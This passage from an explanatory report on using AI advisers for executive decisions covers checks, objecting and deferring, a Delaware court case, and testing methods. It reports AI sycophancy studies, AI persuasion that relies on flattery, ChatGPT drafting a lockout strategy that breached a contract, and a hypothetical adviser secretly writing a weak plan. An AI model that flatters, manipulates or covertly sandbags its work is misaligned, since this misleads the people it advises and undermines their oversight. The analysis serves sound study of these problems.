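The adviser should say exactly how to check the two or three facts that could reverse the recommendation. For the distributor, it could write: "The hospital contracts matter most. I have only the board paper's summary of them, so please ask your lawyer to read the clauses on change of ownership." This would take the lawyer a few hours. Assigning someone to read the original document matters because Skitka's students had perfectly accurate gauges in front of them and still followed the aid.

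### Arguing the other side and imagining failure

Devil's advocacy means assigning someone to argue against a plan. In a pre-mortem, a technique associated with the psychologist Gary Klein, people imagine that the plan has already failed and explain why. Both are popular recommendations, and an AI adviser can do either in seconds. None of the experiments described above tested them on AI advice, so the case for them is indirect.

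The best support comes from two findings. Some trainee anaesthetists did well by looking for evidence against their own conclusions, and Okumura's models usually found the weakness in their advice once he asked them to reconsider it.

A language model can write a convincing case against anything, including a purchase the company ought to make, so only new facts should count, as when the adviser argues against itself. One such fact would be that the larger hospital group put its dental supplies out to tender last spring.

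A pre-mortem may be the better of the two for finding errors of omission, since it gets managers to look for what is missing instead of what is wrong with the argument on the page. The adviser could ask, "It is three years after the purchase, and the distributor has lost half of its sales. What happened?" Someone who knows the business will think of the hospital groups almost immediately. The managers should write down their reasons before they see the adviser's list, or they will probably spend the meeting discussing that list. Half an hour is enough, though a team that does this for every decision will soon produce the same few reasons each time.

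### Asking colleagues

The Nvidia experiment suggests that talking to peers makes forecasts more cautious, and in that case more accurate. But in Skitka's second experiment, two-person crews made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone, even though both members were responsible for watching the instruments.

This may be because the managers' colleagues had not consulted ChatGPT, so they brought views of their own. Skitka's co-pilots watched the same display with the same aid and also had arithmetic problems to work through. A director who reads the adviser's recommendation and then discusses it is in the co-pilot's position. It would be safer to give two colleagues the file without the recommendation, get their estimates, and then show them the advice. Çelebi reports nearly the opposite suggestion, that executives get a first assessment from AI and then have a team debate it.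 The experiment tested neither order, because nobody in it consulted both ChatGPT and peers.

Consulting colleagues takes several people's time, and in an acquisition it may mean telling more people about a confidential deal. Colleagues may also share the executive's blind spots, particularly if they have all worked in the same industry for twenty years. A country manager who has met the hospitals' buyers is likely to add more than another member of the head-office strategy team.

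### Why a second model is a weak second opinion

Asking another AI model is much easier than asking a colleague. The trouble is that models tend to make the same mistakes. If several advisers' estimates are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, then averaging *n* of them reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

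If the models' errors are independent, *r* is 0 and five models count as five. If *r* is 0.6, they count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more models hardly helps, because at that *r* any number of models counts as less than 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. The 0.6 is only an illustration, and nobody has measured *r* for questions like whether to buy a distributor.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether every adviser is right or every adviser is wrong. Suppose five models are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right almost 99% of the time. Now suppose that all five effectively share the same reasoning on 60% of questions and answer independently on the rest, which gives a correlation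 of 0.6. A unanimous answer is then right only 73% of the time, barely better than one model's answer. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which people often treated related signals as independent, so an executive who sees five models agree will probably feel closer to 99% sure.

Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement, because it shows at least one of them is wrong, and the chief executive can ask which fact or assumption divides them. But a large panel will produce some disagreement even when it works well. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certainly right, yet at least two advisers will dissent in 61% of cases. Two or three models are enough, and she should read their answers for facts the first one missed rather than count them as votes.

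### Which checks are worth their cost

Checks take time, and some also do harm by putting people off good decisions. Suppose the adviser recommends buying the distributor, and there is still a 20% chance that the purchase is bad. As before, a good purchase gains €10 million and a bad one loses €12 million. A devil's advocate who stops half of all bad purchases saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 12 = €1.2 million on average. But talking the company out of one good purchase in ten would cost 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = €0.8 million on average. The check would then be worth €0.4 million before counting the time it takes, and it would be worth nothing if it stopped 15% of good purchases.

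If the company could get out of a bad purchase for €2 million, the same check would save only €0.2 million and would do more harm than good. Heavy checking is therefore best kept for decisions that the company can't undo, and checks that seldom raise false alarms are better. A lawyer who reads the hospital contracts will rarely put the company off a sound deal, but someone paid to find objections might do so fairly often.

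For a purchase like this one, the chief executive should write down her own estimate first and have someone confirm the few facts that could reverse the recommendation. A short pre-mortem and estimates from two colleagues who haven't seen the advice are also worth the delay. She could consult a second model too, since that takes little effort, but it shouldn't replace any of these steps. If the company could easily reverse the decision, confirming the main facts would usually be enough.

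A named person should be responsible for each check. *Check the box!*, a 2023 paper on AI in hiring, cites a flight-simulator study in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. It is unclear whether that feeling led to the errors or followed from them, but a board that says "the model looked at the contracts" is wrongly treating the model as responsible for the check.

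The adviser can also make a check hard to skip by building it into the recommendation. If the adviser writes "Buy only if your lawyer confirms in writing that neither hospital group can leave when the distributor changes hands," the executive can't follow the recommendation until the lawyer has read the contracts. A busy executive given "Buy, but consider reviewing the contracts" could buy without reviewing them.

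## Disagreeing with an executive and deferring to the decision

Suppose the lawyer reads the contracts and finds that the larger hospital group can leave if the Polish distributor is sold. The purchase gains €10 million if both groups stay and loses €12 million if one leaves, so it breaks even at a 55% chance that both stay. The adviser puts that chance at 45% and recommends against paying €40 million. The chief executive replies, "They won't leave. Anyway, I want to keep our competitor out of Poland, and it's my call."

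In her reply, she makes a claim about the facts, judges what is worth paying for, and asserts that the decision is hers. The adviser should respond differently to each.

### Facts, values and the right to decide

Whether the hospitals will leave is a question of fact, so only evidence should change the adviser's estimate. The executive's confidence is some evidence if she has predicted similar renewals correctly before, and the adviser can ask whether she has. Her rank is not evidence, and neither is repeating "they won't leave" more firmly.

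The adviser should usually defer to the executive on how much keeping a competitor out is worth, because that is mostly a question of values. At a 45% chance of success, the purchase loses 0.55 × 12 − 0.45 × 10 = €2.1 million on average. If the company would pay €3 million to keep the competitor out, buying is reasonable, and the adviser should say so without changing its 45% estimate. It can still ask whether the competitor is interested in the distributor at all, since that is a question of fact.

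The adviser should always defer to whoever is entitled to decide, who may not be the person in the conversation. If a €40 million purchase needs the board's approval, the decision is not the chief executive's alone. She can overrule the adviser's recommendation, but if she asks for a board paper that omits the hospital's right to leave, the adviser should refuse, because the omission would take the decision away from the board.

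### What agreeable advice does to people

An adviser that gives way on the facts may do harm beyond leaving a bad plan uncorrected. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice more highly and were more willing to use the model again.

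*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in conversations about politics. Agreeable chatbots made people more extreme and more certain in their views, while chatbots that disagreed did the opposite. But people saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the others as biased. The researchers traced the change in views to a one-sided selection of facts, and people's enjoyment of the chatbots to validation. Removing the compliments from a one-sided case for buying the distributor would therefore make it less pleasant to read but probably no less misleading.

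Neither study involved business decisions, and a chief executive has colleagues who may disagree with her. Still, after talking to an agreeable adviser, she could easily be more confident in her plan and think better of the adviser.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document on how their models should behave, and both documents broadly support this kind of deference. Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution*, is the company's "final authority" on what it wants from its Claude models. According to a passage reproduced in *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, Claude should point out things people might not want to hear, avoid empty validation, and be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". The passage treats deliberately vague answers as a form of cowardice.

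*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) also asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. In one of its examples, a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns, but should then try to fix the bug the way the user wants.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec*, described the assistant as a tool and aimed to maximize users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. OpenAI has since revised it more than once. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the October 2026 version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec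 Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

The change from autonomy to intent could matter to an executive. She wants a profitable business in Poland, but the adviser expects her purchase to lose money, so her instruction conflicts with her aim. This conflict is a good reason for the adviser to object but a bad reason to override her, since it could justify almost any disobedience by claiming to know what she really wants.

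The change may be small in practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, which don't help a model with hard cases. A lawful but probably unwise purchase is one such case, and an earlier version of the spec addressed it more directly. Its rule "Highlight possible misalignments", which Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, told a model to voice its concerns when a request conflicts with the user's wider goals, and then to respect the user's final decision.

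The two documents differ more in emphasis than in how an adviser following them would handle the distributor. OpenAI starts with the user's goals, while Anthropic says more about the courage to disagree. Both documents describe intended behavior, which models don't always follow. *SpecEval* cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy. Anthropic also warns that Claude may fall short of its constitution.

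### How to object

An adviser should object early, while the plan is still easy to change. If the chief executive plans to sign a letter of intent in April, she can back out in March with little more than some embarrassment. The objection should be specific enough for her to check. It should also say how serious the problem is, because if the adviser uses the same tone for a weak slogan and a ruinous loan, she will learn to ignore its objections to both.

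It should also offer the version of her plan closest to the original that the adviser could recommend:

> I recommend against buying the distributor at €40 million. The larger hospital group can leave when ownership changes, and I estimate a 45% chance that both groups stay. At those odds, you would lose €2.1 million on average. If a group leaves, you would lose €12 million, which would hurt but wouldn't endanger the company. If you want to go ahead, I suggest offering €30 million now and another €10 million only if both groups stay.

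On those terms, losing a hospital group would cost her €2 million instead of €12 million. She would gain €3.4 million on average from the purchase (0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 2) and still keep the competitor out, though the seller may refuse.

Suppose the seller does refuse, and the board reads about the problem and approves the purchase at €40 million anyway. The purchase is lawful, so the adviser should now help make it work. If the chief executive asks for an integration plan, the plan should concentrate on keeping the hospital groups and shouldn't remind her that the adviser opposed the deal. The adviser also shouldn't write a weak plan because it expects the deal to fail. Askell and colleagues ask Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it isn't doing so. A secretly weak plan is worse than an open refusal, because after a refusal she could ask someone else to write the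 plan.

The adviser can help without changing its estimate. If the bank financing the purchase asks how likely the hospitals are to stay, the adviser should still say 45%.

None of these studies compared one objection with several, so the advice to object only once rests on judgement. Repeating an objection gives the executive no new information and eventually becomes pressure. She may have missed it the first time, so the adviser can put it in the board paper or ask her to confirm that she has read it.

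The adviser should raise the matter again if there are new facts or the stakes rise. If the larger hospital group puts its supplies out to tender before the company signs, the chance that both groups stay might fall to 20%, and the average loss would rise to €7.6 million. The board should hear about this because it accepted a 45% chance. A fall from 45% to 43% isn't worth another discussion. If the executive decides to borrow the whole price against the company's only factory, the odds stay the same, but failure could now mean losing the factory, so the adviser should object again. A new conversation isn't a reason to repeat an objection, but a model that can't see the old one may well do so. Keeping the objection and the decision in the file should prevent that.

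The adviser should stop helping when the work is illegal or would seriously harm others, at least with the part that causes the problem. If the executive asks it to hide the hospital's right to leave from the bank, it should refuse and tell her why. It can still write an honest integration plan. Often it won't be clear whether a step is legal. The adviser should then tell her which step concerns it and ask her to consult a lawyer before it continues.

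### Winning the argument

An AI adviser may persuade an executive even when it is wrong. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

The results from Jones and colleagues give a rough idea of how little persuading an executive should raise an adviser's confidence that it is right. On the first question, where participants felt very sure, the assistant was only about 1.5 times as likely to change their minds when it was right as when it was wrong. By that ratio, an adviser that is 60% sure of its view should be only about 69% sure after persuading the executive. On questions where participants were unsure, persuading them was no evidence that the assistant was right.

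Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with success. That is a good reason to keep flattery out of an objection, even though the association doesn't prove that flattery caused the success. "A leader with your instincts will see the problem" gives the chief executive no information about the hospitals. Invented deadlines and exaggerated losses are just as illegitimate. Askell and colleagues allow Claude to use evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. They also suggest checking whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing how it is trying to influence someone.

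An adviser that uses every means it has to prevent what it sees as a €12 million mistake improves the decision only if it is right, and it will think it is right every time it objects. The participants who best resisted persuasion scored high on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking hard. An adviser that wears down an executive's resistance may therefore be removing one of the few checks on its own mistakes.

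### People outside the conversation

The case for deferring to an executive on values is weaker when the decision harms other people. Suppose the chief executive wants to close a plant with 180 employees to save €3 million a year. The employees will lose their jobs, and none of them can correct the adviser or argue with the chief executive.

The adviser doesn't represent the employees, and an executive who plans to close a plant has probably thought about them already. A general reminder that closures affect families wouldn't tell her anything new, but she may not know the details. For example, 40 employees might qualify for an early pension if they worked four more months, and keeping the plant open until then might cost about €1 million in delayed savings. The adviser should tell her this once, including the cost, and accept her answer.

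Both companies' documents support giving weight to people outside the conversation. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's value of care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing its interests. A similar approach seems right for the employees. An adviser can help to close a plant lawfully, but it should refuse to help conceal that the plant had contaminated the town's water, whoever made the decision.

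### The Krafton case

In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), Vice Chancellor Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery describes a chief executive who received unwelcome advice from ChatGPT and then asked it for a way around the problem. Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, had bought the studio behind the game *Subnautica* in 2021. It paid $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. This conditional payment, called an earnout, works much like the extra €10 million in the offer for the distributor. The contract left the studio's two founders and Ted Gill, who managed the business, in control of its operations. Krafton could fire them only for specified kinds of misconduct.

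In May 2025, Krafton's main forecast for the sequel, *Subnautica 2*, implied an earnout of $191.8 million, about twice what Krafton thought the studio was worth. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, considered the contract a bad deal and feared looking like a "pushover". Maria Park, the company's head of corporate development, warned him that firing the three leaders probably wouldn't remove the earnout and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which answered that the earnout would be difficult to cancel.

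Kim then asked ChatGPT what to do if the studio wouldn't agree to a deal. It drew up a strategy that included:

- telling the public that quality and fans' trust came first
- locking down the rights to publish the game and access to its code
- preparing materials for a legal defence, with outside advice

It had also suggested an internal task force, which Kim set up to negotiate a deal or take over the studio. Over the next month, Krafton followed most of the recommendations. It locked the studio out of its account on Steam, the online shop where it planned to release the game, and posted a message to fans that falsely said the founders were considering an invitation to lead the sequel. On 1 July it fired all three leaders, saying they intended to release the game too early.

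Will found that Krafton's justifications were pretexts and that it had broken the contract. The court put Gill back in charge, ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam, and extended the earnout deadline by 258 days. The parties settled in July 2026. Wilson reports in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit* that Gill stepped down again and that the game's developers will receive much larger bonuses.

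As far as anyone can tell, ChatGPT's first answer was a sound objection. Kim admitted deleting relevant logs, including that conversation, so the court couldn't see what he had told the model or how strongly it had warned him. The later strategy is harder to defend. Kim was entitled to think the contract was a bad deal, but that didn't change what Krafton owed. The contract also let the studio, not Kim, decide when to release the game. ChatGPT deferred to the wrong person when it helped Krafton lock down the publishing rights.

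A better adviser would have helped Kim negotiate a smaller payment or work out what it would cost to break the contract openly. It would have refused to plan the lockout unless lawyers confirmed Krafton had the right to do it. It would also have mentioned the studio's other staff. Some of them stood to share in the earnout, and key staff left after the takeover.

### Who answers for the decision

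The court held Krafton responsible for the breach. ChatGPT's part in the plan did not excuse the company and became evidence against it, because the strategy helped show what Krafton had been trying to achieve.

The law firm Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that executives' conversations with AI may not be privileged, and so may have to be disclosed in court, if they don't involve legal advice from a lawyer. An executive might therefore prefer an adviser that doesn't put its objections in writing. The adviser should object anyway, and suggest that she take sensitive legal questions to her lawyer.

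The ruling concerned a company's breach of contract, so it didn't settle whether directors are personally liable for following bad advice from an AI. Section 141(e) of the Delaware General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers and employees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on an outside expert, if they reasonably believe the advice is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. The statute calls such an expert a "person", and it is doubtful that a language model counts as one. Directors who want this protection would be safer if an officer or outside expert checked the model's work and presented the conclusions to them as his or her own.

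## Testing an adviser

A board that wants to use an AI adviser for a €40 million purchase should find out beforehand how good the adviser is. The company can test it at four levels: grade the text of its answers, compare its answers to pairs of nearly identical prompts, run trials to see what people decide with its help, or record what happens after real decisions. Grading text is the cheapest, and recording outcomes is the slowest. The first two can reveal faults within days, but only trials and real outcomes show whether people decide better.

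### Grading the text

A grader can tell from the text alone whether an answer contains what it should. If the file shows that two hospital groups account for more than half of the Polish distributor's sales, anyone can check whether the recommendation mentions them. A grader can also check the arithmetic, and whether the answer gives a probability and a condition that someone could verify.

Ratings of overall quality are much less useful. Ozturk Birim and colleagues found that advice looked equally actionable whether or not anyone had clarified the question. Their 16 managers also barely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.16 between two managers' ratings. The average ratings were high on every criterion, which makes it hard to tell a good adviser from a mediocre one.

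Claude's ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with the managers' average, which the paper compares favourably with the 0.16 between pairs of managers. This comparison overstates Claude's advantage, because averaging 16 managers' ratings removes much of the noise. On these figures, one manager's ratings would have a correlation of roughly 0.34 with the average of the other 15. Claude's correlation is still higher, but a model can predict managers' ratings well because it has the same weaknesses as they do.

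One weakness of human raters is that they like confident prose. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), crowd workers missed more factual errors and inconsistencies in assertive answers than in others. When the researchers made a model less assertive, the workers reported more factual errors than in its ordinary answers, but experts found fewer.

Models used as judges also favour formatted answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and bullet points. In a sample of 30 pairs, four of the models chose the formatted answer 73–97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two people. The order of the answers had almost no effect, but Soumik tested this with identical answers, where a tie was the obvious verdict. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but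 Biased?* (2026) lists other known faults. Model judges may overlook bad reasoning when the final result is correct, and fake references sway both models and people.

Good style can hide bad reasoning even in long professional documents. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes models that took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. The examiners thought the models' style and language were exceptionally good, but no model wrote a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and based on the right law. The examiners knew enough law to see these faults, but a director may not know the market well enough to see similar faults in an equally polished board paper.

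Graders should therefore answer narrow questions, such as "Does the answer say when the hospital contracts end?", and see every answer in the same plain format. They can also compare how sure the text sounds with the probability the adviser gives. This is worth checking because *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.06 between how assertive a model's text sounded and the model's internal certainty. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) contains a prompt for scoring assertiveness from 0 to 1. However, the prompt gives the maximum score to an answer that avoids the question, which would include a refusal to recommend anything. A company should change that rule before using the prompt.

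### Changing one thing at a time

In a paired-prompt test, the tester writes two prompts that differ only in a detail that shouldn't affect the decision, and checks whether the recommendation changes. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer. Option order, the user's hopes and the framing of the request have all changed models' answers in earlier studies, so a company should test at least those, along with rank.

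| Change | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | "Should we buy the distributor or renew the agreement?" | "Should we renew the agreement or buy the distributor?" |
| Stated preference | "I hope we can buy." | "I hope we can avoid buying." |
| Rank | "I am the chief executive." | "I am an analyst in the finance team." |
| Framing | "Advise me on this purchase." | "Assess this purchase as an academic case." |

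The wording of a preference shouldn't add possible evidence. If the user says, "I've met the hospitals' buyers, and I hope we can buy," a change in the estimate could be reasonable. Similarly, the academic version shouldn't ask the model to examine causes unless the advisory version does too.

The test then has four steps:

1. Write about 100 case files, some with a clear answer and some close.
2. Run both versions of each prompt in new conversations, and run one version a second time without changing it.
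3. Record the recommendation and the stated probability each time.
4. Count the reversals, and note which way each one went.

The repeated prompt is there because a model's answers vary by chance:

unjustified reversals = reversals between the two versions − reversals between identical runs

Suppose the recommendation reverses in 8 of 100 files when the prompt stays the same, in 11 when the options swap places, and in 24 when the stated preference changes. The order of the options probably made no difference, but the preference caused about 16 reversals. If 21 of the 24 reversals favored the option the executive preferred, the adviser is sycophantic. The tester should also look at the probabilities, because a fall from 75% to 60% might leave this recommendation unchanged but reverse the next one, where the break-even probability is higher.

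An adviser that always recommended buying would pass all of these tests. The set therefore needs pairs of prompts that differ in one decisive fact and should lead to different recommendations. For example, both hospital contracts might run for three more years in one version and end in three months in the other. Prompts with a flawed premise, such as an absurdly low sales target, also need a version with a sensible premise, to catch a model that objects to everything.

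A few pairs prove very little. An adviser that reverses its recommendation in 60% of such pairs would get through three without a reversal about 6% of the time. If an adviser gets through 100 without a reversal, its true reversal rate is unlikely to be above 3%. Even then, the test shows only that the adviser is consistent, and its recommendations could still be wrong.

### Scoring stated confidence

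To find out whether an adviser's probabilities are any good, the company has to compare them with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Consider three advisers who each assess many possible purchases, 60% of which would succeed. The first always says 90% and scores 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.33. The second always says 60%, which is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.24. The third says 80% for the better half of the purchases and 40% for the rest, matching each group's actual success rate, and scores 0.20.

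The table also shows how much a company would gain by following each adviser. As with the distributor, a good purchase gains €10 million and a bad one loses €12 million, so buying breaks even at a 55% chance of success.

| Adviser | Brier score | What the company buys | Average gain per purchase considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 90% | 0.33 | Everything | €1.2 million |
| Always says 60% | 0.24 | Everything | €1.2 million |
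| Says 80% or 40% | 0.20 | The better half | €2.8 million |

The calibrated adviser that always says 60% is worth no more here than the overconfident one, because both lead the company to buy everything. Calibration is therefore of little use without discrimination, the ability to tell good purchases from bad ones. Overconfidence becomes expensive when the break-even probability is higher. If a failure lost €30 million, buying would break even at 75%, and a company that believed the overconfident adviser's 90% would lose €6 million per purchase on average.

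Brier scores are comparable only when they cover the same questions. If 95% of the events in a test happen, an adviser with no skill can score about 0.05 by always saying 95%. A fair test compares the adviser with a forecaster who always gives the average success rate.

The test also needs about 160 forecasts to have a four-in-five chance of telling the adviser that scores 0.20 from the one that scores 0.24. No company makes that many acquisitions, so the forecasts have to cover smaller events, such as whether a customer renews or whether a regulator decides by June. But an adviser that forecasts renewals well may still be poor at judging whole acquisitions.

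### Trials with decision-makers

Even well-calibrated advice can fail to improve people's decisions if they follow it at the wrong times. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures whether people follow advice at the right times, using two ratios from a judge-advisor experiment. The ratios exclude cases where a person's first answer already matched the advice, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on it.

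relative AI reliance = people who switched to right advice / people who started wrong and received right advice

relative self-reliance = people who kept their right answer / people who started right and received wrong advice

Suppose 60 managers each make one yes-or-no purchase decision and initially disagree with the adviser. Forty start with the wrong answer and receive correct advice, and 30 of them switch, so relative AI reliance is 30/40 = 0.75. The other 20 start with the correct answer and receive wrong advice, and only 8 keep their answer, so relative self-reliance is 8/20 = 0.40.

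Twenty managers were right before the advice and 38 were right after it, but 40 would have been right if everyone had copied the adviser. These managers fall just short of the standard set by Schemmer and colleagues, who count reliance as appropriate only if people with advice do better than both the people alone and the AI alone.

A trial should report both ratios, because a change to the adviser can improve one and harm the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice than explanations that only pointed to features of the case. But people who saw examples were less likely to keep their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. A combined figure can hide such differences. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance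 by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, yet people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

The ratios also don't show whether the advice helped overall, because that depends on how often the advice is right. If 20 managers had received right advice and 40 had received wrong advice, then at the same ratios the advice would have corrected 15 answers and spoiled 24. Trials often include far more wrong advice than people would meet in practice, so the company should recalculate the result for the error rate it expects.

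### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

If people use advice badly, the company needs to know whether they follow it too often or in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by comparing real participants with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information.

Suppose the adviser quotes a contract or an account in 36 of the 60 disagreements and is right in 32 of those 36. In the other 24, it relies on a general claim and is right in only 8. An ideal decision-maker would follow the adviser in the 36 and keep her own answer in the 24, so she would be right 32 + 16 = 48 times.

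The managers followed the adviser 42 times (30 times when it was right and 12 times when it was wrong), 6 more than the ideal. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow it 42 times would be right 46 times. So the managers lost 48 − 46 = 2 right answers by following the advice too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. They lost another 46 − 38 = 8 by following it in the wrong cases, which is called discrimination loss. The paper divides both losses by the most right answers that combining the two sets of judgements could add, here 48 − 40 = 8. Telling these managers to trust the adviser less would gain them very little, and they instead need help to see which advice rests on a document.

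Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with questions from the American law school admission test. Participants followed the AI more than was ideal, as the original researchers had suspected, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even perfect use of their judgement would have added almost nothing. A company should therefore test an adviser on cases where its managers know something that the adviser doesn't.

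The difficulty is working out what an ideal decision-maker could have known. When every case is different, a calculation that treats each result as predictable sets the ideal too high. Grouping similar cases avoids this but can set the ideal too low. Because acquisitions differ so much, the method suits trials with many similar cases much better than a company's own acquisition history.

### What earlier trials found

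Most experiments suggest that people decide better with AI than without it, but not as well as whichever is better alone, the person or the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of the better of the two. For decisions between fixed options, the shortfall was 0.27.

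People and AI together did best when people alone were better than the AI. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classified bird photographs with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. This is probably because people who know a subject well can also tell when the AI is wrong about it.

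Better models haven't removed the problem. The same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35, though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results, which might mean that an executive should judge whether the hospitals will stay and leave the cash-flow model to the adviser. But those studies may have differed in other ways too.

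*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the 2024 result may be too pessimistic because the studies rarely let people learn. It cites a survey in which only 6 of 124 studies gave participants feedback on outcomes. The criticism is fair, but it matters less for consequential decisions, because executives also get very little feedback.

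A trial for executives therefore needs to compare decisions made by managers alone, by managers with the adviser, and by the adviser alone. Without the last group, almost any competent adviser will look good. The participants should be real managers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used people with no particular expertise. The studies also used three different definitions of appropriate reliance, so a company can't easily compare its results with theirs.

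Managers should hold a real conversation with the adviser instead of accepting or rejecting one line of text. This makes reliance harder to measure because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, someone may accept a model's argument but not its recommendation. Testers should record each manager's choice and probability estimate before and after the conversation, along with any documents the manager opens. They can also plant a known error, such as a misread contract clause, to see whether managers check the adviser's work.

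### Why real outcomes are hard to use

People can easily misread real outcomes when they use them to test an adviser. When a purchase fails, the warning signs in the file look much clearer than they did beforehand, and directors tend to blame the advice. Reviewers who don't know the result can judge the original file more fairly.

The company also never sees what would have happened with the options it rejected. Suppose an adviser assesses 100 possible purchases, the company buys the 40 it recommends, and 28 of them succeed, a rate of 70%. If 65% of the rejected purchases would also have succeeded, the adviser hardly distinguished good purchases from bad, but if only 10% would have, it distinguished them very well. The company's records would look the same either way. The company can track a rejected distributor that someone else buys, but the new owner may run it better or worse than the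 company would have. A better approach is to ask the adviser for forecasts whose outcomes don't depend on the decision, such as whether the hospital groups will still be customers of their current supplier next year.

Testing the adviser on past decisions, known as backtesting, is quicker, but the model may have information about the outcome. If asked about a well-known acquisition from 2019, it may have read how the deal turned out. Changing the names helps only if the model can't recognize the company from its figures, which the tester can check by asking it to name the company. The case file may also hint at the outcome if whoever compiled it knew which facts turned out to matter. The safest backtests use events from after the model's training data ends, files written at the time, and no web search.

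Three other methods each solve part of the problem:

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Shows the result of every option within hours | The designers' rules decide what works |
| Prospective forecasts | The answer can't leak, because nobody knows it yet | Only events that resolve soon are practical |
| Early indicators | Come from the real decision, within months | May not predict the final result |

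A simulation can score decisions without a judge who might prefer good prose. The chief-executive test by Dai and colleagues uses fixed rules to score each plan. Many of its scenarios accept several strategies, each with its own range of acceptable amounts, which is sensible because good executives would also disagree. But a model can score well by matching the designers' view of strategy, even if that view is wrong.

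Prospective forecasts, like those in the Kickstarter tournament, are the most trustworthy of the three. The company records each forecast with a date and can't change it later. For a market entry, the adviser could forecast first-quarter sales and the date of the import licence.

Tracking early indicators is the only method that follows the actual decision. For the distributor, these might be whether both hospital groups are still ordering after six months and how many of the sales staff have left. The company should choose the indicators before it buys, or managers will later pick the ones that look good. A manager whose bonus depends on hospital orders can raise them with discounts that ruin the profit, so the indicators should include the margin.

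### A minimum test set

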